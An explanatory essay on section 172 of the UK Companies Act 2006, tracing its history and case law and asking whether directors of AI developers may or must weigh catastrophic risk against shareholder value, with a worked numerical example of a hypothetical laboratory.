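# Section 172 of the UK Companies Act 2006 and the directors of AI companies

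## What does section 172 require, and why was it written that way?

Section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006*, which came into force on 1 October 2007, sets out the central duty of UK company directors. They must act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members as a whole. In doing so, they must have regard to employees, business partners, the community, the environment and the long term. The section is based on what lawyers call enlightened shareholder value, the view that directors serve the shareholders, and do so best by attending to the long term and to the other groups on whom the company depends.

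Companies that develop artificial intelligence are a hard case for such a duty. An AI system may injure people who hold no shares in its developer and have never dealt with the company, and the damage could be catastrophic, meaning far more than the developer could compensate. Whether section 172 allows or requires directors to weigh that kind of harm against profit depends largely on a few dozen words in the section and the arguments that led to them.

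A company is a separate legal person. It can own property, make contracts and sue, and it is liable for its own debts. Its members are its shareholders or, in a company without shares, the people who belong to it under its constitution. Members usually have limited liability, so if the company fails, they lose only what they paid or promised to pay for their shares. The rest of the loss falls on creditors, including anyone the company has injured and cannot pay. The directors manage the business, acting together as a board.

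Under section 170 of the Act, directors owe the section 172 duty to the company as a legal person. In *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others v Costa* (2026), a UK Supreme Court judgment, Lord Briggs said that they owe it to the company rather than to its shareholders. An employee or a neighbour therefore has no claim under section 172, however little the board considered them.

### What the words mean

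The government's explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* treat both what counts as success and how to achieve it as matters for the director's own good-faith judgement, so that courts would not retake decisions about strategy. Briggs held in July 2026 that good faith covers conduct as well as belief, so a director may not deceive the rest of the board in pursuit of a plan he sincerely thinks best. The words "most likely" require the director to choose the option he thinks most likely to promote success, even if he considers another option tolerable.

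The Act does not define success. Lord Goldsmith, then Attorney General, told the House of Lords on 6 February 2006 that success is "what the members collectively want the company to achieve", and that for a commercial company this will usually be a "long-term increase in value" (quoted in Cerioni, 2008, *The Success of the Company in S. 172(1)*). On this account, the members set the company's purpose and the directors decide how to pursue it. A board therefore cannot decide by itself that its company exists to protect the public from AI, but the word "usually" leaves room for that purpose if the members collectively want it. Goldsmith's definition is not in the Act, so a court could depart from it, but it is the clearest statement of what the government meant.

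"Members as a whole" means that directors may not serve one group of shareholders at the expense of the rest. A director put on the board by a large investor must still promote the company's success for the benefit of all shareholders.

Then comes the list. Directors must have regard to:

- (a) what a decision is likely to lead to in the long term;
- (b) the interests of employees;
- (c) the need for good business relationships with suppliers, customers and others;
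- (d) the effect of the company's operations on the community and the environment;
- (e) the value of a reputation for high standards of business conduct;
- (f) the need for fairness between one member and another.

Parliament attached these factors to the main duty with the phrase "in doing so", so directors consider the community in the course of promoting success for the members. The subsection does not make the community a second beneficiary. To "have regard to" a factor is to consider it, and the Act does not weight or rank the six. The government warned in its notes that "lip service" would not be enough and that directors would often have to take some action. It added in the same paragraph that a director who acted in good faith cannot be liable for skipping a step that would not have changed the decision, which weakens the warning considerably.

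The words "amongst other matters" mean that the list is not exhaustive. A board may therefore discuss harm from the misuse of an AI system, even though it is not listed, so long as the board can connect that harm to the company's success.

Subsections (2) and (3) adjust the main duty. Under subsection (2), to the extent that a company has purposes other than benefiting its members, its directors must pursue those purposes. The government's examples were charitable companies and community interest companies (a British form for social enterprises), but any company may adopt what the notes call "unselfish" objectives. Subsection (3) makes the whole duty subject to rules that protect creditors. Those rules displace the duty when the company is insolvent, and Parliament left the courts to decide what happens as insolvency approaches.

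### Cakes and ale

Most of this was in the case law long before 2006. *An Accidental Change to Directors' Duties?* (Alcock, 2009) retells *Hutton v West Cork Railway* (1883), in which a railway company that was about to close wanted to make payments to its directors and employees. Lord Justice Bowen accepted that a railway might send its porters to tea in the country at the company's expense, and that it was for the directors to judge whether to do so. But there were to be "no cakes and ale except such as are required" for the company's benefit. Bowen drew on an earlier case in which a candle maker had given its workers a gratuity of a week's wages. That gratuity was lawful because generous treatment improved relations between employer and workers, which benefited the company. The court disallowed the West Cork payments because the company was closing and could not benefit in this way.

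Alcock thinks Bowen clearly had enlightened shareholder value in mind, under an older name. That seems right, and the case also shows the idea's limit. Kindness to outsiders is lawful because of the return it brings, so that justification fails where no return is possible.

Courts sometimes accepted a very indirect benefit to the company. In *Evans v Brunner Mond* (1921), a large chemical company resolved to give money to universities and other institutions for scientific research. An objector argued that any benefit to the company was too remote, that competitors would gain as well, and that the real beneficiary was the wider community. The judge allowed the gift, finding it necessary for the company's continued progress as a chemical manufacturer. Alcock calls that finding "rather contentious" and suspects that the decision went beyond enlightened shareholder value.

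Courts were much stricter when a business was shutting down. In *Parke v Daily News* (1962), the court stopped payments to employees who were losing their jobs, for much the same reason as in the railway case. Parliament responded by permitting such payments and, more generally, by requiring directors to have regard to the interests of employees as well as those of members. Directors owed this second duty, section 309 of the Companies Act 1985, to the company alone, and employees could not easily enforce it. In Alcock's view, it worked mainly as a defence for directors who had already put employees first. It may have helped the directors in *Re Welfab Engineers* (1990), though the judge did not mention it. The judge cleared them after they sold a business to the bidder willing to keep the staff and turned down a higher offer.

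Directors had to act in the interests of "the company", but judges never quite settled who that meant. In *Greenhalgh v Arderne Cinemas* (1951) the Court of Appeal took "the company as a whole" to mean the shareholders as a body, though the case was about how shareholders vote. In *Fulham Football Club v Cabra Estates*, reported in 1994, the same court held that "the company is more than just the sum total of its members."

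### Two answers from the Company Law Review

In March 1998 the Department of Trade and Industry set up a review of company law under a committee of specialists, the Company Law Review Steering Group. The review ran until 2001. The Steering Group asked in whose interests companies should be run, and considered two answers, enlightened shareholder value and a pluralist duty. Under a pluralist duty (now more often called a "stakeholder" duty), the interests of employees, the community and others count for their own sake, and directors may put them ahead of shareholders' interests.

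According to *The Impact of Enlightened Shareholder Value* (Keay and Iqbal, 2019), the Steering Group accepted that the law's ultimate objective was to generate the greatest value for shareholders. Many who shared that objective argued that a company could not achieve it without long-term relationships of trust. Yet some directors managed for the short term because they wrongly believed the law required it. The group thought the objective was sound but misunderstood, so the first option kept it and wrote the neglected considerations into the law.

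*What effect does the enlightened shareholder value principle in the Companies Act* (Kabour, 2021) collects the stronger arguments on both sides of the wider debate between shareholder value and pluralism. Defenders of shareholder value point out that shareholders receive only what is left after everyone else has been paid what their contracts promise, so they bear the risk of bad management. They add that outsiders can judge directors against a single objective, while a director who must serve several groups can justify almost any decision. Pluralists reply that employees and suppliers also invest money and years of work in a particular company, and that a board that looks only to shareholders will leave people outside the company to bear the harm it causes. That last argument applies especially to AI developers, because the people at risk may have no contract to protect them.

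The Steering Group rejected pluralism on the narrower ground of enforcement. In March 2000 it considered two versions. If directors had a power to put other interests ahead of those of shareholders, their discretion "would be unpoliced". If they had a duty to take the other interests into account, the courts might acquire an equally wide discretion and end up deciding how to run businesses. By November 2000 a few respondents were still arguing for a pluralist duty, but the group judged that none had proposed a practicable way to enforce one. It called this "a key objection".

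The argument against pluralism is a good one, but it also counts against part of what the Steering Group chose instead. Employees and communities cannot enforce the duty to have regard to them, just as they could not have enforced a duty to balance their interests. In both cases the main safeguard is the director's good faith. The difference is that enlightened shareholder value gives members, who have some means of enforcement, a single standard to apply.

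The same report of November 2000 also dropped a proposed express duty of honesty. Briggs quotes its reasoning that a company might properly terminate a contract in its own interest, that opinions would differ about whether this was "honest", and that the general law already dealt with theft and fraud.

Some participants later thought that the result had never been in doubt. Collison, Cross and colleagues (2011), in *Shareholder Primacy in UK Corporate Law*, interviewed 15 people, most of whom had been directly involved in the review. One member of the Steering Group called its consideration of the two options a "waste of time". Another remembered little interest in principles. Interviewees who had favoured enlightened shareholder value were generally content with the discussion, while those who leaned towards pluralism were not. The winning and losing sides would be likely to remember it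 that way, so the complaints need some discounting. A stronger criticism was that the review had not discussed evidence from other countries, some of which ran their companies on pluralist lines at the time. Every interviewee agreed that the review was meant to put shareholders first.

The government accepted the recommendation in a 2005 White Paper and put it into a Bill. On 9 May 2006 Lord Freeman, a Conservative, tried to restore the old formula. His amendment would have deleted the new wording and its list, and required directors simply to act in good faith in what they considered to be the interests of the company. The Lords rejected the amendment by 156 to 104, according to UK Parliament's *Company Law Reform Bill* (2006).

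### Did the section change the law?

Keay and Iqbal describe mixed messages from the government about whether section 172 changed the law. It sometimes presented the clause as the successor to the old duty of good faith and sometimes as something quite new. Jonathan Djanogly, speaking for the Conservative opposition in the Commons in October 2006, accused ministers of telling business that nothing would change while telling campaigners that the clause introduced a new concept. He thought the clause plainly altered the common law, and feared that directors would have to work through a checklist before every decision and would face more lawsuits.

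Judges have mostly taken the other view. In 2008, in the first judicial comment on the section, Lord Glennie thought that it did "little more than set out the pre-existing law". Mr Justice Warren wrote in the same year that the old and new duties "come to the same thing". Briggs has now given the Supreme Court's authority to a similar view, that Parliament meant to codify the earlier duty except where the language clearly provides otherwise. Section 170(4) supports this reading, because it requires courts to interpret the general duties in the same way as the old rules. But Glennie made his remark in passing, and Briggs was deciding a case about a director who misled his board, so neither had to rule on what the six factors require.

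Other writers see the opposite change from the one Djanogly feared. Collison and colleagues observe that the section can be read as making the priority of shareholders more explicit, because the new duty refers to the company's members where the old one referred to the company. Attenborough (2014), in *The neoliberal (il)legitimacy of the duty of loyalty*, goes further, arguing that English law had never unequivocally endorsed a shareholder-first company until the Act did. While the Bill was still before Parliament, Keay judged in *Enlightened shareholder value, the reform of the duties of company directors* that "enlightened" shareholder value differed only marginally from the classic kind.

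Both camps can be partly right. The good-faith test and the old cases on cakes and ale carried over largely unchanged. But section 172 probably did change how courts would answer the question that *Greenhalgh* and *Fulham* had left open. While a company is solvent and has no wider purpose in its constitution, a director is now unlikely to succeed by arguing that "the company" is something larger than its members, with interests that include the public's. The director has to show how protecting the public helps the company succeed for those members.

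### Whom the duty binds

Section 172 binds the directors of companies registered in the UK. The Act created a single regime across the UK, including Northern Ireland, as Lord De Mauley reminded a Lords committee in Hansard's *Wednesday 27th April 2011*. The nationality of a company's directors and owners makes no difference. Doing business in Britain does not by itself bring a foreign company's directors under the duty. Djanogly had argued against the clause on this ground. He said most of the multinationals that campaigners had in mind were not UK companies, so however rigid Parliament made the regime, "it will not matter a jot" to them.

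Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its ultimate parent, Alphabet, is a Delaware corporation, as are OpenAI and Anthropic. Delaware law therefore governs what duties the directors of these three corporations owe and to whom. Section 172 applies to the directors of the British subsidiaries through which such groups employ researchers and sign contracts.

A subsidiary often has just one member, its parent, so under Goldsmith's definition its success means, more or less, whatever the parent wants. But the subsidiary is a separate legal person, and its directors owe their duty to it, not to the group. In *Charterbridge v Lloyds Bank* (1970), the directors of several related companies had guaranteed one another's debts with only the group's benefit in mind. The judge asked whether an intelligent and honest director of the particular company could reasonably have believed that the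 guarantee benefited that company, and concluded that he could. A director in London who believes that an AI system is too dangerous to release can therefore press the board on how the release would affect the British company's liabilities, staff and reputation. But that board may have very little to decide if the parent in California trains the system and chooses when to release it.

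## How much freedom do directors have, and who can hold them to the duty?

### The director's judgement and the court's

Courts leave directors a great deal of freedom under section 172. The leading authority, *Re Smith and Fawcett* (1942), predates the Act and concerned a company whose two directors owned all the shares. After Fawcett died, his executor asked the company to register him as the holder of Fawcett's shares. The company's constitution gave the directors discretion to refuse transfers. Smith and a newly appointed fellow director refused, but offered to register about half the shares if the executor sold Smith the rest. Lord Greene held that the directors must use their discretion in good faith in "what they consider – not what a court may consider" to be the company's interests. Smith stood to gain from the refusal, but nobody had proved bad faith, so the Court of Appeal let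 it stand.

The section 172 test is subjective because it depends on the director's state of mind. In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, Mr Justice Trower (2023) explained that a director who honestly but unreasonably believes that a course is best for the company does not breach the duty. The claimant has to prove a lack of good faith. Few directors write down a bad motive, so a court usually has to infer one. Trower held that an irrational decision can be evidence of bad faith but cannot be a breach of section 172 on its own.

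A director's behaviour can provide better proof. In the UK Supreme Court's *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others v Francesco Costa* (2026), the investors had agreed to work towards selling the company by the end of 2019. Costa, the chairman, thought a later sale would fetch more. He kept all but one of the other directors out of the sale process and misled the board into believing that the company was keeping to the agreement. The court declined to second-guess his opinion about the timing, but it judged his conduct objectively and found a clear breach.

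The subjective test also assumes that the director formed an opinion. The *Charterbridge* directors had formed no view about the particular company, so the judge considered what an honest director could have believed. He still upheld the guarantee, so failing to think about the company is not automatically a breach. Directors who fail to do so lose the court's deference, but they can still rely on any good reason an honest director might have had.

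In *Hellard & Anor v Carvalho*, Randall (2013), sitting as a deputy High Court judge, also applied the objective test to directors who unreasonably overlook a very material interest, such as that of a large creditor of a company whose solvency is in doubt. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys now tells directors to check for overlooked interests before they decide. A court probably would not treat public safety as such an interest in its own right, because the duty exists for the benefit of the members. Still, a board that never discussed a danger its own engineers had reported would be in a weaker position than one that discussed it and went ahead.

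Section 174 adds a separate duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence. Here courts do apply an objective standard, based on the knowledge and skill reasonably expected of someone in that job, plus any extra the particular director has. Even so, as Trower explained, a court asks only whether the decision fell outside the range reasonably open to the board.

### When creditors come into it

Members' priority depends on the company's solvency. In May 2009 the directors of AWA paid a dividend of €135 million to its only shareholder, Sequana. AWA was solvent, but the size of its pollution liabilities and the value of its insurance were uncertain. It went into insolvent administration almost ten years later. BTI, which had taken over AWA's legal claims, sued the directors for ignoring the creditors.

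In the UK Supreme Court case *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA and others* (2022), all five judges rejected the claim. They treated the benefit of the members as the directors' normal objective, but confirmed that a common-law rule modifies it when a company is in financial trouble, so that the company's interests include those of its creditors as a whole. The court reasoned that creditors always have an economic stake in the company's assets, and that this stake grows relative to the shareholders' as insolvency approaches.

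The majority held that the rule applies once the directors know, or should know, that the company is insolvent or close to it, or that it will probably end in an insolvent liquidation or administration. The directors must then balance creditors' interests against shareholders' interests, and give creditors more weight as the company's finances get worse. When an insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable, the creditors' interests become paramount, because the shareholders have nothing of value left in the company.

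A real risk of insolvency at some later date does not trigger the duty to consider creditors' interests. AWA's directors did not breach that duty by paying out €135 million while the company had a pollution liability of unknown size, because insolvency was not yet probable. The directors of an AI developer with healthy accounts and a small chance of ruinous liability would be in much the same position, and the people its systems might one day injure are not yet creditors.

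### Who can bring a claim

Employees and members of the public cannot sue for a breach of section 172. The company can, but the board normally decides whether it does, and boards seldom sue their own members. A claim is more likely after a change of control, or after a failure, as with AWA.

A member can sue on the company's behalf, even against the board's wishes, by bringing a derivative claim under sections 260 to 264 of the Act. Holding one share is enough to start. The member must allege negligence, default, breach of duty or breach of trust by a director, and needs the court's permission to continue. The judge first considers the member's evidence, usually on paper, and must dismiss the application if it does not show a *prima facie* case, meaning one that would be given permission if nobody answered it. If the application passes that stage, the court holds a full permission hearing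 in which the company and the directors take part.

Under section 263, the court must then refuse permission if a person acting in accordance with section 172 would not continue the claim. A member who accuses directors of breaching section 172 must therefore also pass a test based on that section before pursuing them. If the claim passes that test, the court considers matters such as whether the member is acting in good faith, and has particular regard to the views of members who have no personal interest in the outcome.

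Members can also ratify a director's breach under section 239 by a simple majority, not counting the votes of that director or of members connected with the director. The court must then refuse permission to continue a derivative claim over the breach. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in the AWA case that members cannot ratify a transaction that the company enters into when insolvent or that would make it insolvent.

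Any damages go to the company, so a member with one per cent of the shares who sues gains at most one per cent of what the company recovers, while risking the costs of the whole case.

For a wholly owned subsidiary, such as the British arm of an American AI group, only the parent could bring an ordinary derivative claim. A shareholder in the parent can sometimes bring a "double derivative" claim on the subsidiary's behalf, but the common-law rules for this are no easier to satisfy than those for an ordinary claim.

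Members have one route that needs no permission, which is to petition the court under section 994 on the ground that the company's affairs are being run in a way that unfairly prejudices members. Saxon Woods, which held 22.33 per cent of the shares in Costa's company, did this and won an order that Costa buy its shares at their end-2019 value. The remedy protects the petitioner as an investor, so it would be of little use to a member whose real complaint was that the company endangered other people.

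### ClientEarth v Shell

The closest English precedent for a claim about a danger to society is the attempt by ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, to sue the directors of the oil company Shell. ClientEarth held 27 Shell shares when it applied for permission to sue in February 2023. It had to show that the directors were mismanaging a risk to Shell, not just that Shell was helping to warm the planet. The main risk was that the move away from fossil fuels would destroy the value of the company's oil and gas business.

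Shell had promised to become a net zero energy business by 2050, but ClientEarth argued that Shell's strategy gave no reasonable basis for achieving this. Shell had set no interim target for cutting the absolute emissions from customers' use of its products, which make up the vast majority of an oil company's emissions. It was investing in new oil and gas projects and relying on carbon capture and offsets. ClientEarth also alleged that the directors had no plan to comply with a 2021 Dutch court order to cut Shell's emissions by a net 45 per cent from 2019 levels by the end of 2030.

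The claim rested on sections 172 and 174. ClientEarth said that, for a company like Shell, these general duties necessarily included six more specific ones:

- to base judgements about climate risk on a reasonable consensus of scientific opinion;
- to give climate risk appropriate weight;
- to take reasonable measures against the risks to Shell's long-term profitability and resilience;
- to adopt strategies reasonably likely to meet Shell's own targets;
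- to keep those strategies reasonably within the control of present and future directors;
- to take reasonable steps to comply with the company's legal obligations.

If "climate" were replaced with "AI", a safety campaigner could put most of this list to the board of an AI developer. Trower rejected all six. He held that directors must consider the effect of the company's operations on the community and the environment, but that they decide for themselves how much weight to give it. Shell's climate policies and targets counted in the directors' favour because they showed that the directors had considered the subject.

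Trower accepted that Shell faced material and foreseeable risks from climate change, which Shell broadly conceded. The dispute was about the board's response, on which ClientEarth's evidence failed. Its main witness was one of its own senior lawyers, who said he had no expertise in climate science, macroeconomics or oil and gas price forecasting. Trower gave the lawyer's opinions very little weight. ClientEarth needed expert evidence from the outset to show that no reasonable board could have responded as Shell's did. It also had to explain how the directors had gone wrong in balancing climate against everything else that a business of Shell's size must consider, but it had written only about climate.

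The evidence also did not establish a universally accepted method for Shell to reach its targets. A claimant against an AI developer would probably find it even harder to establish such a method, because experts disagree widely about how to limit catastrophic risk from AI. A board could therefore usually find respectable support for whatever it had decided.

Trower also objected to the remedies. ClientEarth wanted an injunction ordering the directors to adopt a climate strategy that complied with their duties, but he thought such an order would be too vague to enforce without constant supervision by the court. He thought that a declaration of breach alone would serve no legitimate purpose, and that shareholders could express their views of the directors' conduct by voting at a general meeting.

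Members had voted 88.4 per cent in favour of Shell's strategy in 2021 and 80 per cent in favour of its progress report in 2022, while those who backed the lawsuit held about 0.17 per cent of the shares. Trower concluded that an independent director would certainly decline to continue the claim, so the court had to refuse permission. He also doubted that ClientEarth was acting in good faith in the legal sense. He did not question its sincere belief that the claim would help Shell, but he inferred from its holding of 27 shares that its real purpose was to advance its own climate policy, and that it would not otherwise have sued.

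That inference makes it harder for campaigners to sue. The Act sets no minimum shareholding, but a charity that buys a few shares in order to sue will nearly always appear to have another purpose. The large investors who could avoid that suspicion had mostly voted for Shell's strategy. Erskine Chambers' *ClientEarth v Shell plc & Ors* (2023), a summary from barristers' chambers that acted for Shell, calls the approach "an obvious impediment" to derivative claims by activist shareholders.

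A company that volunteers arguments at the *prima facie* stage normally pays its own costs of doing so, even if it wins. But on 31 August 2023 Trower ordered ClientEarth to pay Shell's costs. According to Freshfields' *ClientEarth ordered to pay Shell's costs in the latest development*, he considered the case out of the norm, partly because ClientEarth had made serious allegations against every director, had few shares and little support, and wanted to change future strategy rather than recover a past loss. Most claims about a society-wide danger would share several of those features.

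The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on 14 November 2023. In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc & Ors*, Lord Justice Newey found no real prospect of success. He said ClientEarth had no viable case under section 172 because it did not appear to have alleged that the directors acted against what they saw as Shell's interests. ClientEarth's *Court fails to engage with key climate risk arguments* (2023) called the dismissal "misguided" and complained that the High Court had not considered the merits. The complaint is right in that there was no trial, but Trower did examine at length whether the evidence could support one.

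Newey left limited room for claims over climate risk. He wrote that a court can ask whether directors unreasonably failed to give that risk appropriate weight and so breached their duty of care under section 174. He added that expert evidence would not be necessary in every case. A large investor with good experts, challenging an indefensible board decision, might therefore get further than ClientEarth did, but mainly under section 174.

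### The published statement

The Companies (Miscellaneous Reporting) Regulations 2018 require large companies to publish a section 172(1) statement each year, so even people who cannot sue can read the directors' account of how they had regard to the six listed factors. The statement forms part of the strategic report, the narrative section of the annual report. Google DeepMind's British company publishes such a statement. Disclosure also helps litigants, as when ClientEarth built its case largely on documents that Shell had published about its own strategy.

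The weakness is that the board writes the statement about itself, and research on the duty has a similar difficulty. Keay and Iqbal looked for the duty's effects in the annual reports of retailers in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, but those reports show what boards chose to publish. The government commissioned the research company Ipsos to interview executive directors and company secretaries of large companies, and the Department for Business and Trade published the results in October 2025 as *Director perceptions of Section 172 of the Companies Act*. Interviews can reveal what annual reports leave out. But these were qualitative, so they cannot measure how common a view is, and the interviewees were either bound by the duty or advisers to those who were.

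The UK government now proposes to abolish the section 172(1) statement. Its consultation paper of 7 September, *Modernising Corporate Reporting to support long-term economic growth* (2026), argues that annual reports have become long and unfocused because they try to serve too many audiences, and proposes writing them primarily for investors and creditors. Companies had told officials that the strategic report had "lost its way", and the government thinks detailed requirements encourage box-ticking. It also notes that the statement overlaps with other disclosures, and it has promised to cut administrative burdens on business by 25 per cent.

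In place of the statement, companies would describe the resources and relationships that matter to their long-term success, how they manage them, and how those relationships affected the company's decisions. The government would also remove separate requirements to report on the environment, employees, social and community matters, human rights and corruption. Companies would still have to cover these subjects where they are financially material. Some people officials consulted feared that companies would stop reporting on matters that interest other groups. The government replied that a flexible framework would lead boards to engage with such matters more seriously.

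The objection seems stronger than the reply on harm to outsiders. A company would have to report a danger to the public that threatened its revenue, but could leave out one that harmed only outsiders. The government has also asked whether the new rules should cover large private companies, only "very large" ones, or only companies with publicly traded shares. Under the last option, a private British subsidiary of an AI group would not have to publish even the replacement.

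The central proposals in the paper's summary would leave section 172 itself unchanged. Directors would still need to have regard to the six factors, but would no longer have to publish a statement of how they had done so. The paper's closing date for responses is 30 November 2026, and the government aims to publish the outcome within six months of that date.

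## May or must an AI company's directors act on the risk of catastrophe?

Directors may be allowed, but not obliged, to spend members' money on safety. They may also have to consider a catastrophe without having to prevent it. Whether they may or must act depends largely on how much of the damage would fall on the company itself, so it helps to quantify that share.

### A £10bn laboratory

Imagine a UK company that has built a powerful AI system. The company is worth £10bn today and will be worth £11bn if it releases the system safely. There is a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would leave the company worth nothing and do £500bn of harm to other people.

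Release gives the members a 99 per cent chance of £11bn, an expected value of £10.89bn. That is £890m more than the £10bn they would have if the company never released. Release also imposes an expected harm of £5bn on everyone else.

Limited liability explains the gap. If the accident happens, the members lose only their shares, so they bear £11bn of the £511bn total loss, or about 2 per cent. Their calculation would be the same if the harm to others were ten times larger. Release would remain profitable for them until the probability of the accident reached about 9 per cent, when the expected harm to others would be about £45bn.

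Suppose a few more months of testing would remove the risk. The members would avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing £11bn, so the delay is worth up to £110m to them. It is worth up to £5.11bn to the members and the public together.

| Choice | Expected value to members | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Never release | £10bn | None |
| Release now | £10.89bn | £5bn |
| Release after a delay costing £80m | £10.92bn | None |
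| Release after a delay costing £300m | £10.70bn | None |

A director who believes these figures should vote for the £80m delay, because it leaves the members £30m better off than immediate release. The section 172 duty therefore obliges directors to act on the risk here, but only because the members gain. A breach would still be hard to prove. A director who honestly put the risk at 0.5 per cent would value the delay at only £55m, less than its cost, and could vote to release at once.

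The £300m delay costs the members £190m more than it saves them. A director who accepts these figures but delays anyway, purely to protect the public, is acting for people who are not beneficiaries under section 172. That looks like a breach, even if the motive is admirable.

In practice a board would rarely be bound by such figures. If the directors honestly put the risk at 3 per cent, the delay is worth its £300m cost. If they keep to 1 per cent, the delay must bring the company another £190m of benefit, which it would do if a reputation for care made the company 1.7 per cent more valuable after release.

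Regulation can also affect whether a delay benefits the members. If immediate release also carried a 2 per cent chance of a government ban that halved the company's value, the delay would be worth about £220m to them. Competition makes delay less valuable, because the company may lose customers to a faster rival.

Legal liability gives the company a financial reason to prevent accidents that it would survive. A 5 per cent chance of paying £2bn in compensation, for example, justifies spending up to £100m on prevention. But the £500bn accident would already leave the company worth nothing, so further liability would take nothing more from the members. Compulsory insurance could still affect the decision, because the company would pay for it before any accident. A fair premium for £500bn of cover at a 1 per cent risk is £5bn, which would make immediate release a bad deal for the members, though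 insurers might not sell such a policy.

All these calculations assume that directors should maximise expected value, which the Act does not require. With the £300m delay, the company is certain to be worth £10.7bn, more than it is worth today, while immediate release carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin. Read literally, the duty to act in the way "most likely" to promote the company's success could favour the delay. Investors who hold many other shares might prefer the gamble, but a court would be slow to overrule a board that honestly preferred certainty for its members. Directors can therefore probably spend well over £110m on safety, provided they are honestly trying to protect the company.

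### Can the public's loss count as the members' loss?

A catastrophe would destroy the company too, which is one argument for a wider reading. But the calculation already includes that loss, and the company can lose its £11bn only once, whether the accident ruins a city or a continent. The argument is stronger when a company takes the risk repeatedly, since ten releases at 1 per cent each add up to nearly a 10 per cent chance of ruin. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system, the argument is weaker, because the company might be destroyed even if it held back.

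A second argument is that many members are people, who presumably value their survival more than a dividend. Section 172 refers to the "benefit" of the members and does not limit it to money. But directors must produce that benefit by promoting the success of the company, and a member's survival is not corporate success in any ordinary sense. Many other members are funds or companies. The argument works better as evidence of what members want. Lord Goldsmith's definition of success leaves room for members who care more about survival than profit, and they can write that preference into the company's constitution. Assuming it on their behalf is much riskier for directors.

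The argument from diversified shareholders has more economic substance. A pension fund that owns part of the laboratory also owns parts of the businesses that the accident would damage. If the members' other investments would bear 4 per cent of the £500bn, their expected loss on those investments is £200m, which is enough to make the £300m delay worthwhile for them. If the share were about 18 per cent, they would be better off if the company never released the system in its current form.

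However, diversified shareholders suffer this loss as owners of other companies, and section 172 requires directors to promote the success of their own company. A laboratory does not become more successful by giving up £190m to protect a supermarket's share price. Directors must also act for the benefit of the "members as a whole", and a founder whose entire wealth is in the laboratory would pay for the delay and get nothing back. Directors could still consider the views of large diversified investors, who may sell their shares or vote against the board, but they would then be considering the company's own interests.

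None of the three arguments requires directors to count the public's £5bn as a loss. They mostly help a board that already wants to be careful.

### Where an obligation could come from

The 2026 literature on directors and AI gives limited help, because most of it concerns companies that adopt AI rather than those that build it. Ahern (2026), in *Directors' duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence*, expressly sets AI developers aside and asks how far boards may protect employees whom AI might replace. Ahern sorts the duties of directors in Commonwealth and related legal systems into four models:

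- **Shareholder primacy**, as in Australia, Ireland and South Africa, where the statutory duty does not mention other groups but does not forbid directors to consider them.
- **Enlightened shareholder value**, the UK model under section 172.
- **Stakeholder-friendly**, as in Canada and New Zealand, where the statute expressly permits wider considerations without requiring them. New Zealand's government has proposed removing its provision.
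- **Stakeholder value**, as in India, where directors must act in the interests of the company, its employees, shareholders and the community, and for the protection of the environment, with no stated order of priority.

Ahern thinks the UK model changes little for employees, because "have regard to" is vague enough to let boards choose how seriously to take employees' interests. The reasons Ahern gives for treating employees well anyway, such as recruitment and goodwill, depend on employees' relationship with the company. The victims of an AI catastrophe might have no such relationship, so the model probably changes even less for them.

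Riley, a professor of company law, argues more bluntly in *AI and Company Directors* that section 172 requires directors to deploy AI whenever that would enhance shareholder value overall, whatever the effect on employees. If the same reasoning applies to releasing an AI system, the invented laboratory must release its product rather than shelve it. Riley is right about whose interests come first. But the director's own honest judgement decides what will enhance value, so "requires" is too strong whenever the risks are seriously disputed.

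The listed factors create a duty to consider catastrophic risk. A known chance of mass harm bears on at least three of them: the long term, the community and the company's reputation. But the directors decide how much weight to give these factors, as in the Shell litigation. A board could discuss the 1 per cent risk properly, record it in its minutes and still release the system.

The duty of care in section 174 is stricter, because courts apply an objective standard. Riley reads it as requiring due diligence before a company deploys AI and adequate systems for checking its performance afterwards. The law firm WilmerHale's *AI and Directors' Duties*, published in August 2026, advises directors to make sure the company tests AI systems against known failure modes, arranges independent reviews of its controls and reports incidents to the board. WilmerHale thinks directors need a working understanding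 of the company's main uses of AI, not technical expertise. That advice is for companies that use AI in tasks such as recruitment and customer service. A court would probably expect more from the directors of a company whose whole business is building AI.

Ahern also sees section 174 as the easier route for complaints about what a board failed to do. She relies instead on good faith for active concealment, such as when a director who chairs the board's technology committee does not tell the board about faults an audit found in an AI system. An AI developer's director who kept a worrying safety evaluation from colleagues would be in the same position. The Supreme Court's decision against Francesco Costa for misleading his board strengthens that argument.

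Section 174 requires the invented laboratory's board to take reasonable steps to find out how large the risk is. The board does not have to count the £5bn, because directors owe this duty, like the section 172 duty, to the company. If a careless board released the system and the accident happened, a liquidator could sue the directors for the value they had destroyed. The liquidator would share the proceeds among the creditors, including the injured, but no group of directors could pay more than a small fraction of £11bn.

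Law-breaking is the strongest source of an obligation to act. In *Antuzis v DJ Houghton Catching Services* (2019), Lithuanian chicken catchers sued their employer and two people who ran it, Darrell Houghton and the company secretary, Jackie Judge. A director is not normally liable for inducing the company to break a contract if he acts in good faith and within his authority. Mr Justice Lane found that Houghton and Judge could not honestly have believed that their treatment of the workers was morally or legally sound, and held both personally liable. In a passage quoted in Acuity Law's *Directors' Liability*, he said that "the nature of the breach of contract is directly relevant" to whether a director has complied with section 172.

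Crossland Solicitors' *Personal liability of directors* describes Lane's contrast between two directors. One tells staff to pay a supplier late because cash is short. The other runs a restaurant and tells staff to serve horse meat instead of beef, which breaches food licensing rules and damages the company's reputation. Only the first can readily claim to be acting in good faith for the company. Ahern similarly concludes from *Dynamo Recoveries v Nix* (2024), which arose from the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, that a decision to act illegally is clearly not in the company's interests.

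A board that released an AI system after skipping a test required by law would look much more like the restaurant than the late payer. Its directors could not easily defend the decision by showing that the expected fine was smaller than the cost of a delay. The claimants in *Antuzis* had contracts with the company, so a stranger injured by an AI system would need some other legal claim. Company law can reinforce a safety rule by making directors personally answerable for breaking it, but Parliament or a regulator has to write the rule first.

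### DeepMind's British company

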